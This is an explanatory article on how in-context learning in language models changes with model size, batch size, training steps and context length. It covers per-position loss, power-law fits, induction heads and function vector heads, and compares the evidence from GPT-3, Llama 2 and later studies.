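# How in-context learning scales with parameters, data per batch, training steps and context length in language models

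## What in-context learning is and what is being scaled

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict text or do a task better, with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that could learn a task from a few examples in its input. Developers have since trained larger models on more text and with much longer inputs. Researchers still disagree about whether any of these changes makes models better at learning from their input or only better in general.

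### Prediction, loss and a name that appears twice

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its weights) to raise the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, in units called nats. A token given a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 nats, one given 1/100 has a loss of 4.6 nats, and one given 1 has a loss of zero.

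Suppose a language model is predicting each token of this invented passage: "Nobody on the island had heard of Dr Quellmark before the storm. By the time the ferries ran again, half the harbour owed money to Dr Quellmark." After the first "Dr", nothing in the text favours this surname over thousands of others, so the model might give its first token, "Quell", a probability of 1 in 5,000, which is a loss of 8.5 nats. After the second "Dr", it might well give the same token a probability of 80 per cent, which is a loss of 0.2 nats. The weights are the same at both points, so the reduction in loss comes entirely from the earlier sentence. By contrast, the model learned during training that a surname tends to follow "Dr". This knowledge is stored in its parameters and is available without any context. Researchers call this in-weights learning.

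Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, count as in-context learning every case in which context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions. This definition includes simple cases, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and makes learning a task from examples a narrow special case. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that in this broad sense the ability follows from the training objective. The training loss is a sum with one term for each position in the text. A model that brings the sum close to its minimum must bring each term close to its own minimum, and in text with stable statistics that minimum cannot rise as the context grows. Their argument covers text of the kind the model trained on, and leaves open how far the ability extends beyond it. Brown and colleagues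 used the term without deciding whether a model learns a new task from its examples or recognises one it saw in training.

### Two ways to measure it

Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3's accuracy when the input contained K worked examples followed by a new question. They compared this with its accuracy after one example (one-shot) or an instruction alone (zero-shot). GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples on most tasks. Prompting with a handful of examples is called few-shot prompting, and prompting with hundreds or thousands is called many-shot prompting. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent zero-shot, 72.5 per cent one-shot and 86.4 per cent few-shot. The prompts with examples used a fill-in-the-blank format, and Brown and colleagues think the model needed several examples to recognise it, after which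 it could infer that the answer was exactly one word long.

This measure captures something people want from a model, but the final accuracy combines what the examples contributed with what the model already knew. For example, GPT-3 went from 64.3 per cent zero-shot to 71.2 per cent few-shot on TriviaQA, and from 14.4 to 41.5 per cent on WebQuestions. Its final score was higher on TriviaQA, but the examples improved its accuracy far more on WebQuestions. Results also depend on which tasks the experimenter picks and how the prompt lays them out.

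In-context learning can also be measured without tasks, by running the model over many ordinary documents and computing the loss separately at each token position. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, plotted this loss over a context of 1,024 tokens and found that it fell steadily, roughly as a power law in the position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reduced the curve to a single number, the in-context learning score, given here as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. (Their formula has the opposite sign; it is reversed here so that a higher score is better.) They call the choice of positions somewhat arbitrary, but the first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify a text's language and type, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token texts they used.

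Loss by position reflects every use of context at once, from repeated names to a consistent style, so a change in it doesn't show which of these improved. The score is the difference between loss on early and late tokens, so a model can also raise it by doing badly early on. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a "looped" model, which runs some of its layers twice, with an ordinary model of the same effective depth trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The looped model's loss fell further between early and late tokens but was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the sequence. The paper describes later-token improvement and few-shot performance as "related but distinct measurements".

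Average loss can also hide a mistake on the one token a user cares about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model can make a confident mistake on a long input while its average loss on that input comes arbitrarily close to zero.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are a known mechanism behind part of the saving on "Quellmark". In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Olsson and colleagues write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]; in the passage above, A is "Dr" and B is "Quell". The simplest version needs two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position,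 so the position of "Quell" also records that "Dr" came just before it. When the model reaches the second "Dr", the induction head uses that record to find "Quell" and copies it forward as the prediction. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, but it can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" precedes "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and Olsson and colleagues found that their model became worse at predicting that first "Potter" while induction heads were forming during training.

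### Parameters, batches, steps and context length

"Scale" can refer to at least four quantities. The first is the number of parameters, N, which measures the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the parameters that encode vocabulary and position because this gives cleaner trends. In a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network on each token, N could mean the total or the number used per token. The larger of the two models in Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, has 32.1 billion parameters in total but uses 3.8 billion per token.

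The other three describe training. The model processes a batch of B sequences, each C tokens long, and then updates its weights once; that update is a training step. After S steps it has processed

tokens = B × C × S.

C here means context length, though Kaplan and colleagues use it for computation. Their standard run took 250,000 steps, with batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or 524,288 tokens per batch. The run processed about 131 billion tokens, but the whole training set contained only about 22 billion, so a model trained on all of it went over the same text nearly six times.

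With the total held at 131 billion, changing any one of the three forces a change in another:

| Run | Sequences per batch (B) | Context length (C) | Steps (S) | Tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 512 | 1,024 | 250,000 | 524,288 |
| Longer context, smaller batch | 256 | 2,048 | 250,000 | 524,288 |
| Longer context, fewer steps | 512 | 2,048 | 125,000 | 1,048,576 |
| Larger batch, fewer steps | 1,024 | 1,024 | 125,000 | 1,048,576 |

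If an experiment doubles the context length but keeps the total number of tokens fixed, it must also halve either the number of sequences per batch or the number of updates, so any benefit it reports may not come from context length alone. Real training runs also trade batch size against the number of updates. Liu and colleagues trained two models on 6.3 trillion tokens each in the first phase of training, one with batches of 512 sequences over 3 million steps and the other with batches of 1,024 sequences over 1.5 million steps.

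People often use the GPT-3 family to compare model sizes, but its models also differ in batch size and number of training steps. All eight were trained on 300 billion tokens with a context of 2,048 tokens. The smallest used batches of half a million tokens and the largest used batches of 3.2 million, so they took roughly 600,000 and 94,000 steps respectively. Because the largest model had 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest but less than a sixth as many updates, a difference between the two can't be attributed to N alone.

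### Power laws and the loss floor

Much of the evidence takes the form of power laws. In a power law, every doubling of one quantity multiplies another by the same factor, and the exponent sets the factor. For models held back only by their size, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076,

where L is the loss and N₀ a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A model with a loss of 3.00 nats would reach 2.85 at twice the size, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

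Such a curve cannot reach zero, because text is not fully predictable; nobody could have guessed "Quellmark" the first time. The loss floor is the part of the loss that no model could remove, given the available context. Suppose the floor is 2.00 nats and the same 5 per cent reduction applies only to the excess above it. The first doubling then takes the loss from 3.00 to 2.95. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, take it to 2.60, whereas the curve without a floor reaches 1.80, which is lower than any model could achieve. Fits with and without a floor can agree closely over the range of the data but diverge well beyond it, where forecasters want to use them.

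The floor also depends on how much context the model has. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write it as H_n, the conditional entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. This is the uncertainty that remains for a reader who knows the statistics of the text perfectly. H_n falls as n grows, and in their theory the gap between H_n and its value for unlimited context shrinks as a power law in n. They estimated the exponent at about 0.33 for simple machine-written stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia articles, so doubling the context closes about 20 per cent of the remaining gap for the stories and 17 per cent for Wikipedia. An exponent fitted to loss against context length is called a context exponent. These estimates come from the early part of the curve, where the best-trained models had already stopped improving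 with more data.

Nobody knows where the curve of loss against context length levels off. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that context beyond about 100 characters helped little. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the experiment with four open language models. On ordinary web text the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, though on poetry it seemed to level off. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the text's entropy, which is the lowest average loss any model could reach, so the entropy may be well below the measured losses.

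### Context in training and context at use

Context length can mean the length of the sequences a model trained on, which affects the model itself, or the amount of text someone supplies to the finished model. Kaplan and colleagues found that even modestly sized models trained on sequences of only 8 tokens predicted the very first tokens of a text better than their largest model trained on 1,024-token sequences, because the short-sequence models could use all their capacity to predict from very little context.

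Researchers can vary the length of the context without changing the model. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text* (2024) tests three long-context models this way, with between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens of preceding text. Average prediction improved with every increase in length. In almost all settings, doubling the context made more than 40 per cent of tokens easier to predict, so the benefit was not confined to a few names and quotations.

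Within one study, the context length used in training often differs widely from the length of the text supplied to the model. Olsson and colleagues trained on 8,192 tokens and computed their score on texts of 512 tokens. Liu and colleagues used a context of about 4,000 tokens for most of training and extended it to 64,000 only in a last stage of 0.4 trillion tokens, about 3 per cent of the total. A model trained this way accepts a long input, but its effective context length, the length up to which added text measurably improves its output, may be shorter than the longest input it accepts.

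### Learning more, or starting from a better place

Write the loss at position n as the floor H_n plus an excess e_n, the part that a better model could still remove. The in-context learning score then splits in two:

L₅₀ − L₅₀₀ = (H₅₀ − H₅₀₀) + (e₅₀ − e₅₀₀).

Scaling can change only the second bracket, because the first is a property of the text. For example, if a small model has a loss of 3.6 nats at the 50th token and 3.2 at the 500th, its score is 0.4. A larger model with losses of 3.1 and 2.7 predicts better at both positions, but its score is still 0.4 because its loss is lower by the same amount at each. If the larger model's losses are instead 3.1 and 2.5, its score is 0.6, and it has also gained more from the 450 tokens in between.

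When scale lowers a model's loss, the model may be learning more from its context, or it may only have a lower loss at the start of the context. Those who think it learns more point mainly to few-shot results, where the advantage over zero-shot prompting often widens with model size. Olsson and colleagues' measurements suggest that only the starting loss improves, since their in-context learning score stayed near 0.4 nats after an early stage of training in models of very different sizes. A third view is that context competes with knowledge stored in the weights, so a model that has already stored the answer has less need to get it from its input.

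## The case that larger models learn more from their context

The view that larger models learn more from their context developed at OpenAI in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues found signs of this effect in the loss on ordinary text, and Brown and colleagues, a team that included several of the same people, then found it in few-shot results. One of their captions reads, "Larger models make increasingly efficient use of in-context information." In 2023 researchers at Meta reported a similar pattern on much longer texts. The models in all three papers are now old, but supporters of the view built their argument on these measurements.

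To use its context, a model has to recognise what kind of document it is reading, keep track of who is who, and work out what a set of examples has in common. It learns these skills in training and stores them in its parameters, so a model with more parameters can hold more of them. Brown and colleagues reasoned this way before they ran their tests. Loss was already known to improve smoothly with scale, and they thought in-context learning might show similarly strong gains. If they were right, a large and a small model should do about equally well with no context, and the large one should pull ahead as the context grows.

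### Loss at each position

Kaplan and colleagues saw roughly this when they plotted the loss at individual positions for models of many sizes, all trained on 1,024-token sequences. Loss fell steadily with model size at every position except the first, where there is no context. At that position a model can only predict how texts usually begin, and a small model can apparently learn that about as well as a large one.

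This doesn't prove that the larger models learn more from the passage itself. A model also needs earlier words to use the knowledge stored in its weights. It may know the capital of Finland, but it can't use that fact until it has read "The capital of Finland is". A larger model that had only memorised more facts would therefore also improve at every position but the first. The broad definition of in-context learning counts both kinds of improvement, but someone who wants to know whether a model can learn something new from its input would count only the improvement that comes from the passage itself.

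Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a curve to each of six models, with between about a million and several hundred million parameters. Each has the form

L(T) = c + a × T^−b,

where T is the position of the token. The constant c is the loss the model would approach in an endless context, a is the most it could save compared with the first token, and b is the context exponent. The constant c is not the loss floor of the text, since larger models go well below the c of smaller ones. The losses in the last three columns follow from the fits:

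| Model, smallest first | Fitted loss at position T | 10th token | 50th token | 500th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 + 3.2 × T^−0.47 | 5.08 | 4.51 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 3.4 + 4.0 × T^−0.56 | 4.50 | 3.85 | 3.52 |
| 3 | 2.9 + 4.5 × T^−0.56 | 4.14 | 3.40 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 2.7 + 4.9 × T^−0.60 | 3.93 | 3.17 | 2.82 |
| 5 | 2.4 + 5.1 × T^−0.61 | 3.65 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 6 | 2.3 + 5.4 × T^−0.62 | 3.60 | 2.78 | 2.41 |

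Both a, the loss that context can remove, and b, which sets how quickly that loss falls with token position, rise with model size, though two sizes have the same b. Context could reduce the largest model's loss by up to 5.4 nats, and the smallest model's by only 3.2. Each time the position doubles, 65 per cent of the removable loss remains in the largest model and 72 per cent in the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that larger models need less context to detect a pattern.

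On these fits, larger models do learn more from their context, but almost all of the difference arises in the first few dozen tokens. Between the 10th and the 50th token, the largest model's loss falls by 0.82 nats and the smallest model's by 0.57. Between the 50th and the 500th, the losses of all six models fall by nearly the same amount, about 0.32 to 0.37 nats, which agrees with the almost constant in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues later reported. The larger models start with more to gain but gain it faster, so by the 50th token every model's loss is roughly half a nat above its own constant.

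The power law also means that extending an already long context lowers the loss only slightly. In the largest of the six models, loss falls by 1.9 nats from the 1st token to the 2nd, but by only 0.04 from the 512th to the 1,024th. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the law might come from the way correlations between words fade with distance in language, or from some general feature of the architecture and its training, but did not choose between these explanations.

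In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", models trained on 8-token sequences beat the largest 1,024-token model on the earliest tokens. The paper treats this as further evidence that parameters limit the use of context. It concludes that a much larger model trained on long contexts should still have room to improve, which would follow if a long context leaves a model less capacity for each position. But the training objective could produce the same result without any shortage of capacity. The first 8 positions supply every term of the loss for an 8-token sequence but less than 1 per cent of the terms for a 1,024-token sequence, so training on the longer sequences puts far less weight on predicting those positions well.

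Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 774 million parameters learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones. Larger models also reached any given loss in fewer steps. So if two models of different sizes train for the same number of steps, the larger one may do better late in the context partly because it is further along in training.

### The widening gap in GPT-3

The few-shot results are better known. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each one zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot. Their summary chart averages accuracy over 42 tests. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), an annual survey of the field, gives the averages for the largest model, and the rest of this table comes from averaging the individual scores that Brown and colleagues published for each size:

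| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 23.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 29.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| 13 billion | 34.3% | 40.6% | 43.6% |
| 175 billion | 42.6% | 51.0% | 57.4% |

Examples in the context add about 2 percentage points for the smallest model, 9 for the model with 13 billion parameters and 15 for the largest. The smallest model gains nothing from examples after the first. The largest model was trained on no more text than the others and for the fewest steps, so neither more text nor more training steps can explain the pattern.

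The clearest case is a puzzle in which the model must remove random symbols from a word, turning "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l" into "reciprocal". Brown and colleagues designed this and several other tasks to be unlike anything the models had probably seen in training. All five of their scrambling puzzles came with the same instruction, to unscramble the letters into a word, so only the examples showed which kind of scrambling to undo. On the symbol puzzle, the largest model solved 8 per cent of cases with the instruction alone, 45 per cent after one example and 67 per cent with up to 100. The 13-billion-parameter model went from 1 to 7 to 27 per cent, and the smallest model never reached 1 per cent. Stored facts can hardly explain these results, but the task also requires knowledge of English spelling, so they don't show that larger models are better at learning from examples in general.

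Examples also helped the largest model more on arithmetic. They raised its accuracy on three-digit addition from 34 to 80 per cent, and that of the 13-billion-parameter model from 1 to 8 per cent.

The gain from examples varies widely across the 42 tests. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending for a passage, the largest model scored 78.9 per cent without examples and 79.3 with them. It scored under 1 per cent at spelling words backwards, even with up to 100 examples. Ten arithmetic tests and five scrambled-word tests together account for about 60 per cent of the largest model's average gain. On the other 27 tests, the gain still grows with model size, but slowly, from about 3 points at 125 million parameters to 5 at 1.3 billion, 8 at 13 billion and 9 at 175 billion. The steep rise at the top of the summary chart comes mostly from puzzles that only the largest model could begin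 to solve.

Some of what remains has nothing to do with learning a task. In WiC, one of the 27 tests, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Every model scored exactly zero without examples, far worse than guessing, and about 50 per cent with them, no better than guessing. The examples evidently fixed something about the form of the answer but taught the models almost nothing about meanings. But this happened at every size, so it raises all the averages by a similar amount and can't explain why the gap widens.

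Brown and colleagues were more confident in some places than in others. In the caption of the summary chart, they write that it demonstrates that larger models are more proficient at in-context learning. In the text, they write that the gap between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy "often" grows with size and that this is "perhaps" a sign of better learning, and they warn against treating the 42-test average as a rigorous benchmark. The cautious wording fits the evidence better. Few-shot accuracy improved faster with size than zero-shot accuracy on average, and by a very large margin on a few unfamiliar tasks. Whether the models are learning the tasks or recognising ones they already know from training is a separate dispute.

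### Llama 2 and contexts of 32,768 tokens

GPT-3's context was too short to show whether larger models also make better use of a long document. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, took four of Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and trained them further on long sequences. For each model they then fitted the loss as a function of context length c:

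L(c) = (α / c)^β + γ.

Here β is the context exponent and γ is a constant for that model. They found that loss kept falling up to 32,768 tokens and that β was larger in larger models, and concluded that larger models "can leverage the contexts more effectively". This is the most direct support for the view because it concerns the effect of added context itself.

For the 70-billion model, the reported value of 2^−β is about 0.7, which makes β about 0.51. Each doubling of the context therefore multiplies the part of the loss above γ by about 0.7. Suppose γ is 1.50 nats and the loss with 8,192 tokens of context is 1.60. Doubling the context to 16,384 tokens reduces the part above γ from 0.10 to 0.07, so the loss becomes 1.57. Applying the factor of 0.7 to the whole loss would wrongly give 1.12 nats, which is well below γ and so impossible under the fitted curve at any context length.

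A larger exponent doesn't guarantee a larger saving. If a smaller model's loss were 0.14 nats above its own constant and its exponent were 0.4, doubling the context would reduce that excess to 76 per cent of its value, saving 0.034 nats. The larger model in the example above saves only 0.030 nats, despite its higher exponent, because its loss was already closer to its constant. Comparing how much two models gain from extra context requires all three fitted constants for each model.

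The exponents are also hard to compare because each one depends on the constant, γ, fitted with it. Suppose a model's loss is 1.70 nats at some context length, 1.64 at twice that length and 1.598 at four times. If γ is 1.50, the loss above γ shrinks by exactly 30 per cent at each doubling, and the exponent is 0.51. If γ is 1.30, an exponent of 0.21 fits the same three points to within about 0.005 nats. The two curves would be nearly impossible to tell apart over that range, though one exponent is more than twice the other. An apparent rise in β with model size could therefore come partly from errors in γ. Measuring over a wide range of lengths reduces this problem, and the range here was reasonably wide, but the problem remains when each model has its own γ.

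The four models also differed in how they were trained. Xiong and colleagues trained the two smaller ones on sequences of 32,768 tokens and the two larger ones on sequences of 16,384. All four processed 400 billion tokens in 100,000 steps, or 4 million tokens per batch, so each batch held about 120 sequences for the smaller models and about 240 for the larger. The larger models also used half the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. One might expect longer training sequences to help the smaller models at long range. If they did, the comparison understates the advantage of size, but no one can tell from these four runs how much each difference contributed.

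More parameters help little if the architecture keeps the model from using distant text. In early tests, Xiong and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter model to repeat the first sentence of a long input. They found that it could not make effective use of text more than about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after extensive training on long sequences. They traced the problem to Llama 2's position encoding, which weakens attention to distant tokens, and changed one setting to reduce that effect. Someone comparing model families with different position encodings could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of size.

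### Whether the exponent belongs to the model or the text

Applying these fits to the models of 2026 assumes that the exponent keeps rising with size, and later research gives some reason to doubt that the exponent is a property of the model at all. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, two features of the training text determine how loss falls with data. One is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, which is described by an exponent d. Their learning curves for different context lengths n line up when the amount of training text is measured in units of n^(2d). If d were 0.5, for example, a model would need twice as much training text to make equally good use of twice the context.

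On this account, a small model's curve may be shallow only because the model falls short of what the text allows. Adding parameters would bring the model closer to the curve set by the text, but the exponent would stop rising once it reached that curve. The amount of training data could also limit the use of long contexts, however large the model. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of data and the context length but not the number of parameters, so their results don't test whether the pattern in the Llama 2 fits holds for newer model families.

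The choice of curve also affects where a difference between small and large models appears. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a reciprocal law to describe the loss at each token position in models of different sizes. A reciprocal law has the position in the denominator and no adjustable exponent, so the difference has to appear in the other constants. The same measurements could then show larger models gaining more from their context with no change in the exponent.

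## The case that the amount of in-context learning is fixed early in training

In 2022 Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and several of their co-authors worked with Catherine Olsson and others on a paper that seems to contradict their earlier view. They measured the in-context learning score, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, throughout the training of models of many sizes. In every model with more than one layer, most of the increase in the score came during a short period early in training. After that, the score changed little with further training and differed little between models of different sizes.

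### A jump, then a plateau

The evidence comes from 34 transformers, each trained once. Six form a series for comparing sizes, with 13 million, 42 million, 200 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Most of the others are small models with one to six layers, which Olsson and colleagues saved every 50 steps to follow the early changes closely. Some of the small models have only attention heads and no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other main component of a transformer, which processes each position separately. All the models had a context of 8,192 tokens.

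The score started below 0.15 nats, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. For the large models, this rise came only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. A score of 0.4 means that the probability a model gives to the true token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. At 0.15, it is less than 1.2 times as high. The models kept improving after this phase change, but their losses at the two positions fell by about the same amount.

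The final in-context learning score was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter model. One-layer models were the exception, and their scores stayed small.

The jump also shows up in other measurements. Before it, loss largely stopped falling after about the 50th token of the context, and afterwards it kept falling well beyond that point. The training curve has a bump at the same time, where loss briefly fell faster instead of falling more and more slowly as it normally does over training.

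### Where larger models get ahead

The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens was somewhat arbitrary, so Olsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the last token of the context (the 8,192nd) as the end point and a range of earlier tokens as starting points. The six large models still differed only slightly. From some starting points the smaller models gained a little more, perhaps because they were still extracting easy information that the larger models had already extracted.

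The larger models predicted better at every position compared, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. Likewise, in the curves Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, the gap between the smallest and largest models at the 10th token is 84 per cent of the gap at the 500th.

The two groups therefore disagree more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Larger models are better at in-context learning if that includes using the first ten tokens well, which a score that starts at the 50th token doesn't measure. The claim that the amount of in-context learning is fixed applies only to what a model gains from later context.

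Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models get ahead so early in a text partly because they have learned more about the world in training. Given the opening words of an article about the French Revolution, a large model might predict "Robespierre" and "guillotine", while a small one might not predict them until they had appeared in the article. The small model then has more left to learn from the article.

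### Why the score might be constant

An equal gain may also be harder for a better model to achieve. Early in training, a model can reduce its loss a lot by learning which words tend to follow which, and what remains is harder to predict. If a small model's loss falls from 3.6 to 3.2 nats over the context, it drops by 11 per cent. The same 0.4 nat gain is a 17 per cent drop for a larger model that starts at 2.4. Olsson and colleagues think the larger model may be doing more difficult in-context learning for the same score. They say they can't explain why greater ability and greater difficulty should cancel out so exactly over a thousandfold range of model sizes.

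Another possibility is that the text determines the score. Suppose that, at any scale, a model's loss exceeds the floor (the lowest achievable loss) by the same amount at both positions. The score then equals the difference between the floors at those positions. In that case, the extra 450 tokens of context lower the loss by about 0.4 nats for any model that can use them, and more scale couldn't raise the score. This is hard to check because nobody knows the floor for real text.

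### The evidence for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, are responsible for most in-context learning. Their first evidence was that these heads appeared abruptly in the same period as the jump in the score. They identified the heads by feeding the models a repeated sequence of random tokens and measuring how much attention each head paid to the token that an induction head should copy. No such heads formed in one-layer models. In a sample passage, most of the predictions that changed during the jump involved repeated words.

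For a stronger test, they changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position. A key normally describes only the token at its own position, so an induction head relies on an earlier layer to add information about the token before it. In the "smeared-key" models, each key is a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

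new key at position j = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1),

where each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. This makes an induction head possible in a single layer. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now show it and two-layer models might show it sooner. Both happened. The experiment covered only models with one or two layers, however, so it shows that induction heads are enough to produce a jump in tiny models, and much less about what happens in large ones.

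They also removed heads from the finished small models, one at a time, and measured the score again. In models made only of attention heads, almost all of the score came from induction heads. Removing any one of the other heads usually raised the score, because those heads help with ordinary prediction and the model has more left to gain from context without them.

Independent work supports the mechanism in small models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a simple matching rule. The rule recovered about 65 per cent of the loss difference caused by removing the head, and a version that also matched longer sequences recovered another 10 per cent.

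### Why the evidence is weaker for large models

Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong for small attention-only models but only medium for large models. In models with MLPs, removing a head can disrupt later processing in ways largely unrelated to the head's function. They didn't run a full set of removals on the six large models, which would have taken a lot of compute.

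The timing evidence is also much coarser for the large models, which were saved only each time the number of steps doubled. The four smaller models in that series have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the period when the score jumped. With snapshots this far apart, two changes can easily seem simultaneous when they are not.

Even if induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, both could have the same cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might be learning at this stage to combine attention heads across layers in general. Induction heads would be one result, and a large model could form many others.

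They did find heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another was tested on a puzzle in which each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number that depended on the type of pair. About 65 per cent of its attention went to earlier lines of the correct type, even when the words were different. So an induction head can do more than copy, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

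### Function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested a rival explanation, based on function vector heads, in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Other researchers had found these attention heads, whose output represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding that output to a model's calculations can make the model do the task without useful examples.

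To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. The heads that restored it most were mostly different from the strongest induction heads, but a head's effect on recovery was correlated with its strength as an induction head. Removing induction heads could therefore damage few-shot performance simply because some of them also worked as function vector heads.

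To separate the effects, they removed induction heads while sparing the top 2 per cent of function vector heads, then did the reverse. They gave each model ten examples per prompt and averaged its accuracy over 19 tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. Removing function vector heads hurt it badly, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

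The in-context learning score gave the opposite result. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more, although the difference shrank in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that the score and few-shot accuracy measure very different things.

Kapl and colleagues found the same split in 2026, in three models with effective depths matching a 3-billion-parameter transformer, and their measurements help explain it. Removing function vector heads raised the loss by a roughly similar amount at most positions after the early ones. The score subtracts one position's loss from another's, so most of that increase cancels out. Removing induction heads raised the loss more at later positions, which directly affects the score.

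Induction heads and function vector heads may still be related. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and no head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and then kept rising gradually. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads may be a first step towards function vector heads.

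### Training a model not to copy

If few-shot learning depends on first learning to copy, making copying harder to learn should delay or weaken few-shot learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a model with a billion parameters. Whenever a pair of tokens had already appeared in the context, they left the second token of the repeat out of the training loss. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the 41.7 billion training tokens and removed much of the reward for copying.

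The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent below that of an ordinary model. Its in-context learning score never jumped, and seemed to get worse during training. But on 34 few-shot tasks that call for more than copying, its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's successes came from copying an answer that appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, their model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one 15.1 per cent.

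The choice of tokens caused this, not the smaller amount of training. A model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random could repeat sequences about as well as the ordinary one after 5,000 steps. The results show that few-shot learning can develop without the jump in the score. They don't rule out a need for some induction heads, since the model trained without the copyable tokens still developed a few weak ones.

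Şahin and colleagues then calculated the score only on texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. Even the ordinary model showed no sudden jump on these texts, so the familiar jump mostly reflects the model learning to copy.

This may also explain why the score is the same at every model size. Copying is simple enough for a two-layer model, and the amount of repetition in a text is the same for every model. *ICLEval* (2024), a set of tests for in-context learning, supports this explanation. Larger models had no obvious advantage at exact copying, but they were usually better at working out a rule from examples. Once a model can copy well, extra parameters may mostly improve abilities that barely affect the score.

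### Whether the plateau holds in newer models

No one appears to have published a full replication of the constant score across different sizes of open models with public checkpoints. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, come closest to replicating the early jump. They found that in-context learning improved after induction heads suddenly appeared in Pythia and some small models of their own. Their comparison covers only the first 10 billion tokens, too few to test whether the score then stays constant.

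The three 3-billion-scale models of Kapl and colleagues are a more direct test of the plateau, and it didn't hold. In all three, the score fell during training because predictions early in the context improved more than later ones, while few-shot performance rose. The final scores also differed between models, so architecture can affect the score too. Each model was trained only once, and on different data from Anthropic's, so these results don't conclusively refute the plateau. But they are a good reason not to assume that 0.4 nats, or any other constant, applies to current models.

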